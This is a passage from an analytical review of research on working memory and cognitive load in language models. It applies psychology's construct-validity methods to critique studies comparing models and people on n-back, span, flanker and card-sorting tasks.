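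Wang and colleagues wanted models that forget as people do. Developers test products such as tutoring programs with user simulators, which are models that stand in for human users. A simulated student who never forgets is a poor test of a lesson. The researchers therefore limited models to a store with four slots for short summaries, following Cowan's estimate of human working memory capacity.

With this store, five of the nine models dropped from repeating 20 digits to repeating between 7 and 9, close to the human average. Claude Opus 4.6 still repeated 20, presumably by packing many digits into each slot despite instructions not to. Cowan's problem with chunks applies here too, because four slots limit memory only if something also limits what each slot can hold.

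The store also raised some scores. On n-back, one version of Qwen3 30B went from 0% without it to 85% with it, and Llama 3.3 70B went from 32% to 87%. A smaller memory can't have helped them remember more, so something other than limited memory must have caused their low scores, perhaps the answer format.

Models often made different errors from people even when their scores became human-like. When people got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71% of the time. The figure was 94% for models with the four-slot store, because they tended to give the start of the list and drop the rest. It was 56% for models that the researchers had only reminded that people have limited memory, because these models typically changed one or two digits in the middle of an otherwise correct list.

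*Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (Leong, Tomlin and Linzen, 2026) compares people and models question by question. In the study, 201 adults listened to short passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the mirelon, and then picked out the true statements about them. Restating each fact raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, and adding a passage about a similar thing lowered it by 5.2.

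Some models with restricted memories matched people's overall accuracy and showed interference effects of about the same size. So did models after researchers randomly deleted some of their notes, for example by keeping only four of twelve facts. Nobody thinks people forget by random deletion, so even matching people on both measures is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

After the competing passage, people accepted more false statements (14.4%, compared with 10.9%). The typical model did not, but its accuracy fell because it missed more true ones. No model closely matched people in which questions it found difficult, although people who heard different versions of the passages largely agreed with one another on which were difficult (r = 0.88). Part of the difference may arise because people heard the passages and models read them, and invented names are harder to recognise in writing after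 being heard once.

### Patterns learned from human text

Even a close match between a model's errors and human errors might not result from a limited capacity. Language models learn from text written by people, who may organise it to suit human memory, for example by putting important facts at the beginning and the end. A model that learned this pattern could favour both ends of a list without having a memory that works like a person's.

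Janik (2023) argues for this explanation in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*. He gave GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by unrelated text and an unfinished sentence about one of the people. GPT-J did best on facts from the beginning and end of the list, as people do. Repeating the list after a gap also helped it more than repeating it immediately.

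Janik gives two reasons to think that the advantage for recent facts comes from training rather than the transformer's design. A model with only 70 million parameters, which encodes position in the same way, did not show the advantage. And GPT-J did badly when the question came almost immediately after the list, but improved as he inserted up to about ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" in between. If the design simply favoured nearby text, the added repetitions should have made GPT-J worse.

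These are good reasons to think that models learn the pattern, but weaker evidence that it comes from human memory. Recent words help to predict the next word in almost any document, so a model could learn to favour them from text that human memory never shaped. Training the same network on computer-generated sequences would help to test whether the pattern depends on text shaped by human memory.

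Another human-like pattern raises the same issue. After recalling one item, people tend to recall one that was next to it in the list. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) cites earlier work that found a similar tendency in attention heads of trained transformers. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tests whether this pattern comes from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what followed it. Induction heads help predict any text that repeats itself, even if human memory did not shape that text.

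Janik makes an exception for interference. A transformer retrieves information by matching, so two facts about the same person may both match a question about that person and compete, regardless of the text the model learned from. In his experiments, adding ten facts about people already on the list reduced accuracy more than adding ten facts about other people, even though none of the added facts contradicted the original ones.

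Later results support this exception. Cao and colleagues used made-up names in their larger fan experiment, so GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have learned its errors from particular texts. That possibility is harder to rule out in their false-memory test, because its word lists come from a well-known 1995 experiment that may be described in the model's training data. Imitation also does not explain Chattaraj and Raj's results well. If models had picked up the usual human pattern of interference from text, new values should have disrupted old ones more, but in all 39 models old values disrupted new ones more.

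## Checking whether different measures of working memory agree

Working memory is supposed to be one capacity that many tests draw on. If a language model has such a capacity, whatever makes it better or worse at one of these tests should do the same on the others. No single test can establish this, however good its controls are. Psychologists faced the same problem with people and developed methods for it in the 1950s.

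### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the construct that researchers say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to judge this when there is no perfect standard to compare the test with.

Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Students' scores correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0.50 means that one measure accounts for a quarter, or 0.50 squared, of the variation in the other.) Anxiety could explain this result, but so could academic ambition, since ambitious students would mind failing more. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals.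 A test of ambition should correlate with career goals, so anxiety is now the better explanation.

Showing that the test measures anxiety requires both convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with the other anxiety measures, and discriminant validity, meaning that it has no link to career goals.

Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs its "nomological network". For human working memory, the network includes the findings that a second task interferes with it and that people who score highly on tests of it resist distraction better. A researcher who uses the term for a language model implies that these predictions hold for the model too, unless they say which ones they are dropping. Researchers have to agree on the network before they can agree on what counts as evidence. Someone who equates a model's working memory with its context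 window will accept some tests, but someone who uses the term for intermediate results the model doesn't write out would reject them.

A weak correlation between two tests meant to measure working memory is hard to interpret, because either test may be flawed or there may be no single capacity for them to measure.

### Agreement that rules something out

In 1956, the psychologists Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen argued for "converging operations", experiments that together eliminate rival explanations of a result. Suppose people take longer to report a swear word that flashes on a screen than a neutral word. They may be slower to see it, or they may hesitate to say it. Repeating the experiment with more swear words would give the same result under either explanation, but asking people to press a key instead of speaking could show which is right.

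Two measures can also give the same number when they measure unrelated things. Green's *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. The match means nothing without a concept that connects the two readings. Gong, Wan and Wang reported an n-back limit of three for both people and ChatGPT, but this match has a similar weakness because the two limits were based on different criteria.

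### A matrix of capacities and formats

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned these ideas into a procedure. A test score depends on both the trait the researcher wants to measure and the method used to measure it. For example, someone who is good at multiple-choice tests will do a little better on a multiple-choice test of anything. To separate the two influences, researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlate all the scores.

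One of their examples is a 1937 study in which E. E. Anderson measured hunger and thirst in rats with an activity wheel and with a box where the rat had to cross an obstruction. On the wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each did with its own retest. Hunger scores on the wheel and in the box correlated at only 0.48, and thirst scores at 0.33. The scores depended more on the apparatus than on whether the rat was deprived of food or water.

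The table below applies the method to working memory and vocabulary. Subjects take two tests of each, one in which they write out the answer and one in which they answer yes or no. All the correlations are invented.

| Pair of tests | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working memory (written) and working memory (yes/no) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Vocabulary (written) and vocabulary (yes/no) | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
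| Working memory (written) and vocabulary (written) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Working memory (yes/no) and vocabulary (yes/no) | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Working memory (written) and vocabulary (yes/no) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Working memory (yes/no) and vocabulary (written) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.83 |

Pattern A supports the claim that the tests measure working memory. The correlation between the two working memory tests is well above zero, and higher than either test's correlation with a vocabulary test, even one in the same format. Campbell and Fiske also require the traits to relate to one another in the same way whatever the method, but this is informative only with three or more traits.

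Pattern B defeats the claim because the format determines the scores, as the wheel did for the rats. Pattern C defeats it too. The two working memory tests correlate at 0.85, but vocabulary predicts each of them just as well, so a general ability would explain all the correlations in the column. Pattern C is a particular risk with language models because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. A researcher who gave them only the two working memory tests would see the 0.85 correlation but not that vocabulary predicts the scores equally well.

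### How well human tests agree

Tests of human working memory agree less than you might expect from their shared name. By 2007, n-back was the dominant test in brain imaging, while researchers who studied differences between people mostly used operation span, in which people remember items while checking sums. Few researchers had given both tests to the same people. In *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task* (2007), Kane, Conway and colleagues gave both to 132 students, along with Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles that measures reasoning.

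Kane and colleagues scored the 2-back and 3-back tests in eight ways each. Only two of the 3-back scores correlated significantly with operation span, at 0.22 and 0.17, and none of the 2-back scores did. The researchers estimated that n-back and operation span share 2–5% of their variance.

Random error in the scores lowers any correlation, but it can't explain one as low as 0.22. The 3-back score that correlated more strongly with operation span had a reliability of 0.81, where 1 means no random error. Even if operation span had a reliability of only 0.70, correcting for error in both scores would raise the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.29.

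Both tests predicted reasoning. Operation span alone accounted for about 11% of the differences in puzzle scores, and adding 3-back raised this to 24%. If the tests measured the same thing, 3-back should have added little. Kane and colleagues knew of no theory of working memory that would have predicted this result.

At 3-back, the students correctly rejected 75% of ordinary non-matching letters but only 64% of lures, so n-back does require people to resist a familiar wrong answer. Some psychologists consider this ability the core of working memory, which makes it more surprising that performance on the lures barely correlated with operation span.

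Kane and colleagues suggest that the answer format may be responsible. In operation span, people recall the words without a cue, whereas in n-back they only recognise whether a letter matches. In a separate study, people recalled the word from n places back, and their scores correlated with operation span at about 0.50. Recall and recognition may depend on different abilities, or the two tests may agree partly because both use recall, as in Pattern B. Adding a recall test of something other than working memory would help decide between these explanations.

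Psychologists who specialise in working memory avoid relying on one test. Mashburn, Tsukahara and Engle call it a mistake to think that a single task can reflect a construct. But psychologists in general do not hold their measures to a high standard of validation. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown because few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify it.

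A model that does well on span tests and badly on n-back may still resemble a person. But a human-like n-back score is little reason to expect human-like scores on anything else.

### Five memory tests on six models

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful scores for comparing tests in language models. De Langis, Park and colleagues tested six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families, on n-back, forward and backward digit span, operation span and reading span. Reading span works like operation span, except that the subject judges whether sentences make sense instead of checking sums. Because a model's score can depend on the prompt's wording and layout, they averaged over thirty versions of each prompt.

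| Model | 3-back | Operation span | Reading span | 15 digits backward | 50 digits forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 93% | 97% | 21% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69% | 92% | 98% | 59% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 99% | 92% | 18% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 99% | 94% | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85% | 96% | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 72B | 70% | 93% | 97% | 51% | 100% |
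| People (approximate) | 75% | 53% | 48% | 0% | 0% |

De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models have a larger working memory capacity than people, performing similarly to them on n-back and scoring higher on every other test. The human figures are rough estimates from other studies with different procedures.

The n-back comparison is weak. Four of the six models scored between 67% and 72% at 3-back, and always answering "no match" would score 67% if the sequences had the same share of matches as Gong, Wan and Wang's. Some models also did poorly at 1-back, where they only had to remember the previous item. Qwen2 72B got only 78% right, although it made no mistakes at 1-back in Hu and Lewis's version of the task.

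The digit spans are more informative. All six models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly, but their scores for repeating 15 digits backward ranged from 0% for Qwen2 7B to 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. The difficulty must lie in reversing the digits rather than in too small a store, because a model that can repeat 50 digits evidently has access to 15.

De Langis and colleagues infer that models can store a lot but are limited in processing it at the same time. That is possible, but models may also have had much less practice at reversing lists than at copying them. People would get better at reciting the alphabet backward with practice, and we wouldn't say that their working memory had grown. Training a model on reversal and then testing it on other tasks that require rearranging items would help to distinguish these explanations. If only reversal improved, the original score mostly measured practice.

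The complex spans have a similar ambiguity. The models did very well by human standards, but reading span required recalling only two to six words at a time, so a model that can copy 50 digits could have done better. De Langis and colleagues attribute the errors to the extra processing. However, the models were told to give the words since the last recall, and the earlier words were still in the conversation, so a model could lose points by mixing up the sets, which would be interference from old items.

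### Whether the scores rise and fall together

De Langis and colleagues don't report how strongly the memory tests correlate with one another across their six models, but we can calculate this from the average scores. The correlation between 3-back and reading span is −0.72, so models that did better at one tended to do worse at the other. Nearly all of this comes from Qwen2 7B, which had the best 3-back score and the worst reading span. Without it, the correlation is −0.14. The correlation between 3-back and backward span is −0.04 with all six models and 0.72 without Qwen2 7B.

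One model can change the result this much because there are only six. With six subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In Kane and colleagues' study, the correlation of 0.22 came from 129 students (they excluded three outliers), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.38. We can therefore be fairly confident that the human correlation is weak, but we can hardly tell whether the correlations for these models are positive or negative.

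Even operation span and reading span, which have nearly the same design, correlate at −0.28 across the six models. This is partly because scores vary so little. Every model scored between 92% and 99% on operation span, so small chance differences could change their order. Campbell and Fiske warned that a restricted range of scores lowers correlations. Forward span is an extreme case, since every model scored perfectly on it and it therefore can't correlate with any other test.

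### Flankers and card sorting

In people, working memory scores are related to attentional control (the ability to prioritise relevant information over distractors) and cognitive flexibility (the ability to adapt when the rules change). De Langis and colleagues tested whether models that exceed people in working memory also do well at both.

The researchers tested attentional control with the flanker task. The subject sees a row of letters and responds only to the middle one, giving one answer for X or C and another for B or V. In X X C X X, the outer letters call for the same answer as the middle one. In B B C B B, the outer letters call for the other answer, and people respond more slowly because they have to ignore those letters. The researchers could not time the models, so they measured accuracy. On conflicting rows, the models got 40–60% right, compared with 93–96% for people. When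 the models answered correctly on these rows, they were less confident than on rows without conflict.

These results suggest that the outer letters influenced the models, but a simpler possible cause is that the models had trouble finding the middle letter. The rows had between 5 and 11 letters, and a model has to work out which one is in the middle, whereas a person sees it on a screen at a glance. When all the letters call for the same answer, a model can be right without finding the middle one. Putting brackets around the middle letter would remove this extra demand and keep the conflict. If accuracy on conflicting rows then rose to human levels, the problem had been locating the letter.

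The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task tested flexibility. The subject matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the choice was right. After 10 to 15 cards, the rule changes without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right. With instructions like those given to people, the six models got between 12% and 32%. Explaining the strategy helped most of them, and with the clearest layout Qwen2 72B reached 52%, the highest score of any model.

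A subject who sorted every card by colour would be right about a third of the time, since each rule applied for about a third of the test. Most models did no better with the standard instructions. People's most common error was sticking to the old rule after it had changed, which made up 12% of their answers, while all other errors made up 9%. The models stuck to the old rule in at most 10% of their answers, but made other errors in 39–81%. De Langis and colleagues explain that the models rarely learned a rule well enough to persist with it. The models' low scores are therefore weak evidence of how flexibly they would give up a rule they had learned.

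### The missing link to working memory

De Langis and colleagues conclude that models lack the human correlation between working memory and these other abilities, because models score above human averages on span tests and below them on the flanker and card-sorting tasks. But we can't tell from these averages whether the models with better memories are also better at the other tasks. Similarly, if we know only that ten-year-olds are worse than adults at both chess and running, we can't tell whether the best chess players among them are the fastest runners.

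In the published scores for the six models, backward span correlates with card sorting at 0.32 under the standard instructions, 0.74 when the prompt explains the strategy, and 0.32 when the prompt also has headings. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.74 correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.97, so the results are compatible with no relationship or with one much stronger than is usual in people.

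A strong correlation between the two tests would not show that both measure working memory either, because larger models tended to do better on both. De Langis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a model's number of parameters and its average span performance. The correlation matrix would need to include a test unrelated to working memory, such as vocabulary, to check whether the scores follow Pattern C.

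### Models that reason in writing

De Langis and colleagues also tested two smaller reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They wanted to know whether written reasoning could serve the same function as Baddeley and Hitch's central executive.

On flanker rows with conflicting letters, reasoning raised accuracy from 47% to 91% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 64% to 98.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The models wrote just as much when all the letters agreed, whereas people take longer only when the letters conflict. This suggests that much of the writing went into a step that both kinds of row require, plausibly finding the middle letter.

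Reasoning did not reliably improve backward span or reading span. In card sorting, the reasoning version of Llama scored 14–30%, no better than the ordinary version's 28–33%. Qwen3 8B reached 53% with the strategy instructions, but it was compared with Qwen2 7B, a model from an older generation, so reasoning may not explain the score. Some of the reasoning did not finish within 30,000 tokens or included made-up cards.

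All of these models are small or older. Newer models in Wang, Tomlin and colleagues' study had near-perfect memory scores, so these weaknesses may not persist. If they don't, researchers would need harder tests to check whether scores on different measures agree.

### A capacity that depends on the instrument

Two versions of one test can also disagree. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many entity-task pairs a model can keep track of. The prompt assigns a task to each of several entities and then asks for the task of one of them. Capacity is the number of pairs at which accuracy falls to the midpoint between the model's score with one pair and chance (4%). For a model that gets 96% right with one pair, the midpoint is 50%.

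They first ran 30 models on a coarse range of list lengths. Three versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, each had a capacity of three pairs. They then remeasured a smaller set with new code that recorded the whole accuracy curve. This time the GPT-2 models fell below the minimum score for a single pair, so they had no measurable capacity. The capacity of OPT 1.3B, another old model, rose from 10 pairs to 38.1.

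Ravulapalli and Chadha report the GPT-2 result as a difference between instruments and check whether it affects their conclusions. Leaving those models out hardly changes the main comparison in the first set, between models with older and newer training methods. But a reader who saw only the first set of results might have said that GPT-2 has a working memory of three items, which is close to Cowan's estimate for people. The second instrument gives no figure to compare with that estimate.

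Measured capacity also depends on the baseline used for scoring. Ravulapalli and Chadha inserted 256 tokens of unrelated text before the question and measured capacity again. Suppose a model gets 96% right with one pair and no added text. With the text, it gets 60% right with one pair, 49% with three and 31% with ten. If we keep the original halfway point of 50%, its capacity with the text is three. If we recalculate the halfway point from its new single-pair score, the threshold drops to 32% and its capacity is ten.

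In the real data, the median model kept about 54% of its capacity by the first method and 96% by the second. The added text mainly made the models worse at recalling even one pair. Whether that counts as a smaller working memory depends on which method was chosen before looking at the results.

Behaviour on this test cannot distinguish poor storage from poor access, however the test is scored. Ignoring lucky guesses, a model that is right half the time may have kept every pair and found the correct one on half the trials, or kept only half the pairs and found the correct one whenever it was there. Ravulapalli and Chadha prove that any accuracy curve is consistent with both explanations.

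### Whether models can stand in for people

Psychologists who correlate two tests across people rely on having many people who differ in many ways. Even dozens of language models are a poor substitute. Ravulapalli and Chadha's 30 models come from only ten families, two of which supply six models each. Four of the models are one OLMo 2 model at successive stages of training, all with a capacity of 16, so they are more like repeated tests of one subject than four separate subjects.

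Treating models from the same family as independent exaggerates the evidence. When Ravulapalli and Chadha compared older with newer training methods, the difference had a p-value of 0.0005 across individual models but 0.012 across families. It was still significant, but a weaker difference might not have been. The same problem affects de Langis and colleagues' study, whose six models come from three families, and the correlation of 0.21 that Chattaraj and Raj found between two kinds of interference across 39 models.

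Similar training makes this worse, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and may share strengths and weaknesses that have nothing to do with a common capacity. Model size is another hidden cause of correlation between measures. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Comparing models of the same size would help, as comparing children of the same age does, but it would leave even fewer models to compare.

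Using more prompts doesn't make up for having only six models. Thirty versions of a prompt give a steadier average for each model and show how much the score depends on wording, which was a lot for the flanker and card-sorting tasks.

Researchers could create a better population by training many small models with the same design and varying the data or the random starting values. They would know exactly how the models differed, which psychologists never know about people. But the results might not apply to the much larger models that people use.

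### Agreement within one model

A correlation across subjects can only reflect ways in which the subjects differ. If every car in a fleet has the same engine, engine power explains none of the differences in their speed, even though no car could run without its engine. Likewise, two measures of working memory may correlate weakly across models even if both depend on a capacity that every model has to a similar degree. A strong correlation also doesn't show that every model relies on the same capacity.

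Ravulapalli and Chadha found a pattern across models that did not hold within individual models. Across 29 models, those with higher capacity tended to represent the entities in more varied directions (r = 0.64), which might suggest that models make mistakes when those representations overlap. The researchers checked this in seven models by trying to predict which trials would go wrong. The position of the pair in the list predicted errors with a score between 0.593 and 0.843, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding overlap as a predictor improved the score by less than 0.005.

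Cronbach and Meehl describe an alternative that doesn't need a population. The experimenter changes something in a subject that should affect the construct and checks whether the test score changes too. They cite evidence that brain surgery patients did worse on a maze test but not on conventional verbal tests. Stanley Porteus, who invented the maze test, took this as a sign that it was the better measure of planning.

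A researcher could add similar but irrelevant items to a language model's prompt and see whether its scores on n-back, backward span and the recall of pairs all fall by related amounts. Scores on vocabulary questions in the same prompt should hardly change. If they fall too, the added text has probably made the prompt harder in general. The memory tests should also differ in format. If all three required the model to copy an item from the prompt, the scores could all fall just because copying had become harder.

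An experiment on one model is better evidence than a correlation across six, because the researcher controls what changes and can repeat the test thousands of times. It is also closer to how Baddeley and Hitch made their case for working memory in people. But the result may be peculiar to that model. Repeating the experiment in several unrelated model families would address this, with each family counting as one replication, however many models it contained.

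## Testing claims of overload and limited attention

Language models often give worse answers when a prompt is longer, messier or more complicated. To call this overload is also to claim that different demands draw on one limited resource and that the answers get worse because it runs short. If that is right, removing one demand should free some of the resource and improve the model's performance on the others. Removing it would not help if the model performed poorly on the others for a separate reason.

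Researchers can test for a shared resource by adding an unrelated task, which should lower accuracy on the main task, more so when the main task is already demanding. Removing one demand should also free capacity for another, even if the two have little in common. Baddeley and Hitch's experiments with irrelevant items relied on this reasoning.

The two tasks should have different content, because similar tasks may interfere with each other even when there is enough general capacity for both. For example, someone who reads one story while listening to another may mix up the words. *Influence of homophone processing during auditory language comprehension on executive control processes*, a study of people, therefore paired listening with a flanker task that involved no words. Earlier studies had used a test that involves reading, so their results might have come from overlap within language.

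### Explaining known failures as overload

Two papers from 2025 used cognitive load theory to explain failures that other researchers had already documented. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) discusses how models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text, and how their performance drops by 39% when a task is spread over several turns of conversation. Adapala attributes such failures to irrelevant text that crowds out relevant information, and to earlier topics that continue to interfere after the subject changes.

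These failures may have nothing in common except long prompts. A model could overlook the middle of a text because of patterns it learned in training, and do badly in conversation because an early wrong guess stays in the text it reads. To show that the failures involve one resource, researchers would need evidence connecting them, for instance that reducing one kind of demand also reduces the errors that another causes.

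Adapala also tested models on 200 questions that require several steps of reasoning, with and without irrelevant text and changes of task. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B got every question wrong, even with nothing added. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 85% right with nothing added, but its accuracy declined significantly as the share of irrelevant text grew.

Cognitive load theory can explain any outcome unless researchers measure demand and capacity beforehand. If a model fails with nothing added to the prompt, researchers can attribute the failure to high intrinsic load. If it fails only when the prompt contains irrelevant text, they can attribute the failure to high extraneous load, and if it copes, they can conclude that it has capacity to spare. Adapala acknowledges critics who say that load theory can become unfalsifiable in this way.

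The paper makes one riskier prediction, that performance collapses once total load passes a tipping point. It reports Gemini's decline as a slope, which describes gradual change. This would count against a tipping point if we knew what load was supposed to trigger the collapse. Without knowing that, we can always explain a gradual decline by saying that the load was still too low.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, looked for signs of load inside the model by measuring how widely it spreads its attention weights. The spread increased with the difficulty of arithmetic problems, from 4.44 to 5.04 on their scale. They interpret this as a sign that the model's attention is reaching its limit. But a harder problem may require information from more parts of the prompt, in which case the model could spread its attention more widely without being overloaded.

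Shang and colleagues' other measure was perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. As instructions became more complex, perplexity fell from 120.50 to 85.35 on hard tasks and rose from 3.37 to 3.45 on easy ones. They count both changes as support, because instructions can reduce load when a task is hard and add to it when the task is easy. This prediction could have failed, since complex instructions might have helped equally on both. But perplexity on the easy tasks was already so low that it had little room to fall, and it rose by only about 2%.

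Shang and colleagues also cite Gong, Wan and Wang's n-back study as direct evidence that models have a human-like working memory, so the doubts about that study apply here too. They describe load theory as a "design lens" and use it to design a system in which several models divide the work. That use is easier to defend, because engineers can judge the system by its results whether or not its models were ever overloaded.

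### The same problem presented differently

Gupta, Liu and Zou (November 2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, provide much better evidence about the effect of presentation, because they kept each problem fixed and changed only how the prompt presented it. They used three kinds of problem. In the maths problems, someone gains and loses objects, and the model works out how many are left. In the chain problems, one thing turns into another over five steps, and the model traces the final thing back to the first. In the analogy problems, the model infers a rule from examples, such as putting an exclamation mark before a code, and applies it to a new code.

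The researchers made five changes, one at a time: adding unrelated problems as distractors, making the distractors more like the target problem, giving the model a second task, shuffling the statements, and replacing a name with an indirect reference such as "the latter". The table shows the average accuracy of five open models, each with 4 to 14 billion parameters, before and after each change. Each figure comes from 200 problems per model.

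| Change in presentation | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 distractors instead of none (19 for analogies) | 89.3% → 75.3% | 93.3% → 78.6% | 75.5% → 38.3% |
| Distractors more like the target | 87.8% → 79.7% | 93.8% → 97.8% | 52.3% → 21.0% |
| Multiplication as a second task | 88.3% → 85.1% | 97.2% → 94.3% | 45.0% → 38.6% |
| Statements shuffled across problems | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |
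| An indirect reference or missing examples | 88.9% → 81.0% | 91.3% → 54.4% | 48.6% → 37.3% |

Shuffling the statements within each problem lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 76.3%, and mixing them with the statements of other problems lowered it to 55.1%. The fall to 55.1% is striking because the correct answers stayed the same. In one problem, Ravi starts with 242 stickers, gives away 63, receives 78 and loses 80. He has 177 left whatever order the statements come in.

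That is good evidence that presentation matters, but the result can be explained without a shared resource. In the mixed version, the model has to find four statements among those of nine other problems, and missing one is enough to make the total wrong. If it found each statement 89% of the time, it would find all four about 63% of the time, which would reduce accuracy from 89.5% to about 56%. A model could also go wrong if it read "Ravi starts with 242 stickers" last and restarted the count. Comparing the wrong totals with those each mistake would produce could help identify the cause.

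The distractors did the most harm when they suggested a wrong answer. In the analogies, similar distractors used a different rule from the target, and accuracy fell to 21%. The prompt allowed only three rules, so picking one at random would be right a third of the time. The lower score suggests that models were following the distractors' rules, which is interference. In the chains, similar distractors raised accuracy. Gupta and colleagues explain that the names in the question were enough to identify the right chain, which explains why the distractors did no harm but not why accuracy improved.

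### Giving a model two tasks

Giving a model a second task comes closest to Baddeley and Hitch's method. Gupta and colleagues asked models to remember three words, count how often "the" appeared in the prompt, or multiply 34 by 26, and to report the result along with the main answer.

| Second task | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.3% | 97.2% | 45.0% |
| Remembering three words | 88.5% | 95.9% | 38.5% |
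| Counting "the" | 82.2% | 94.8% | 40.8% |
| Multiplying two numbers | 85.1% | 94.3% | 38.6% |

Accuracy usually fell, as overload predicts, but mostly by only a few points. The memory task is a weak test, because the three words stay in the prompt and the model can copy them at the end. Remembering three items made virtually no difference to Baddeley and Hitch's participants either. The multiplication task has a similar weakness, because the model reports the product at the end and could do the multiplication after writing its main answer. Experimenters who give people two tasks usually control the timing so that participants have to do both at once.

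The average for maths also hides a result that counts against overload. Having to remember three words lowered the accuracy of four models by 1 to 6 points but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 58.5% to 73%. A multiplication task raised it to 70%. If the second task drew on a limited resource, it should not have improved performance on the first. The extra instruction may have changed how Llama worked through the problem. If so, it could also have changed the other models' approach for the worse.

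Overload also predicts that a second task does more harm when the main task is harder. Adding multiplication raised the error rate from 55% to 61.4% on the analogies and from 2.8% to 5.7% on the much easier chains. The increase in percentage points was larger on the analogies (6.4 against 2.9), which seems to fit the prediction, but the proportional increase was larger on the chains, where the error rate doubled. The chains and analogies also differ in much more than difficulty. A better experiment would add the same second task to easy and hard versions of one problem.

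Gupta and colleagues found large effects in real documents as well. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models about legal contracts and scientific papers, and scored the answers by F1, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with a reference answer. With 49 irrelevant passages around the relevant one, the average score on contracts fell from 74.4 to 47.5.

Some of these tests combine two changes, which should make a shared resource easiest to detect. Making the distractors more like the target lowered scores on contracts by an average of 6.7 points when there were four distractors and 10.3 when there were 49. On scientific papers, it lowered them by 3.4 points with two distractors and 2.7 with six. Even the increase on contracts has a simpler explanation than a shared resource, because each similar passage is another chance to choose the wrong answer. Combining shuffled statements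 with multiplication would be more informative, since the two have little in common.

### A load score from the model's activity

Accuracy shows that a prompt caused trouble but not why. Gupta and colleagues therefore built a score for extraneous load from the model's internal activity as it reads the prompt, before it writes anything. They calculated 30 features of the vectors in the model's layers, which describe how large the numbers are, how evenly the activity is spread, how much it changes from layer to layer, and how closely the context resembles the question. For each model, they trained a small neural network to combine these features into a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on pairs of prompts containing the same problem, one labelled low load and the other high load.

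They judged the score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-load prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen low-load one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every high-load prompt scores higher than every low-load one.

The best evidence for the score is that it barely changes with intrinsic difficulty, so it does not simply detect that a problem is hard. The researchers made maths problems harder by replacing "63 stickers" with "7 boxes of 9 stickers each", and made analogies harder by using a less obvious rule. Accuracy fell by 16.9 points in maths and 56.6 points in analogies, but the score moved by only +6.1% and −6.2%, respectively, of the usual gap between low-load and high-load prompts.

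But this result also makes the score a poor measure of overload. In cognitive load theory, intrinsic and extraneous load add together, so a measure of how much capacity is in use should rise with both. This score stays level while accuracy on analogies falls from 57.4% to 0.8%, so it can at most measure how much load comes from presentation.

The score might instead detect the changes the researchers made. Writing "7 boxes of 9 stickers" was not one of the changes labelled as high load, so a detector of those changes would not respond to it either. To tell the two possibilities apart, Gupta and colleagues trained the score on four kinds of load and tested it on the fifth.

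| Kind of load | AUC when included in training | AUC when left out | AUC after four example pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More distractors | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Similar distractors | 0.933 | 0.579 | 0.755 |
| Second task | 1.000 | 0.458 | 0.971 |
| Shuffled statements | 0.999 | 0.754 | 0.984 |
| Indirect reference or missing examples | 0.718 | 0.470 | 0.539 |
| Average | 0.930 | 0.650 | 0.850 |

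If all five changes filled up one resource, a score that measured that resource should also work on kinds of load left out of training. The average for those kinds was only 0.650, and it falls to 0.565 without the result for the number of distractors. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no single direction in the model's activity captures extraneous load.

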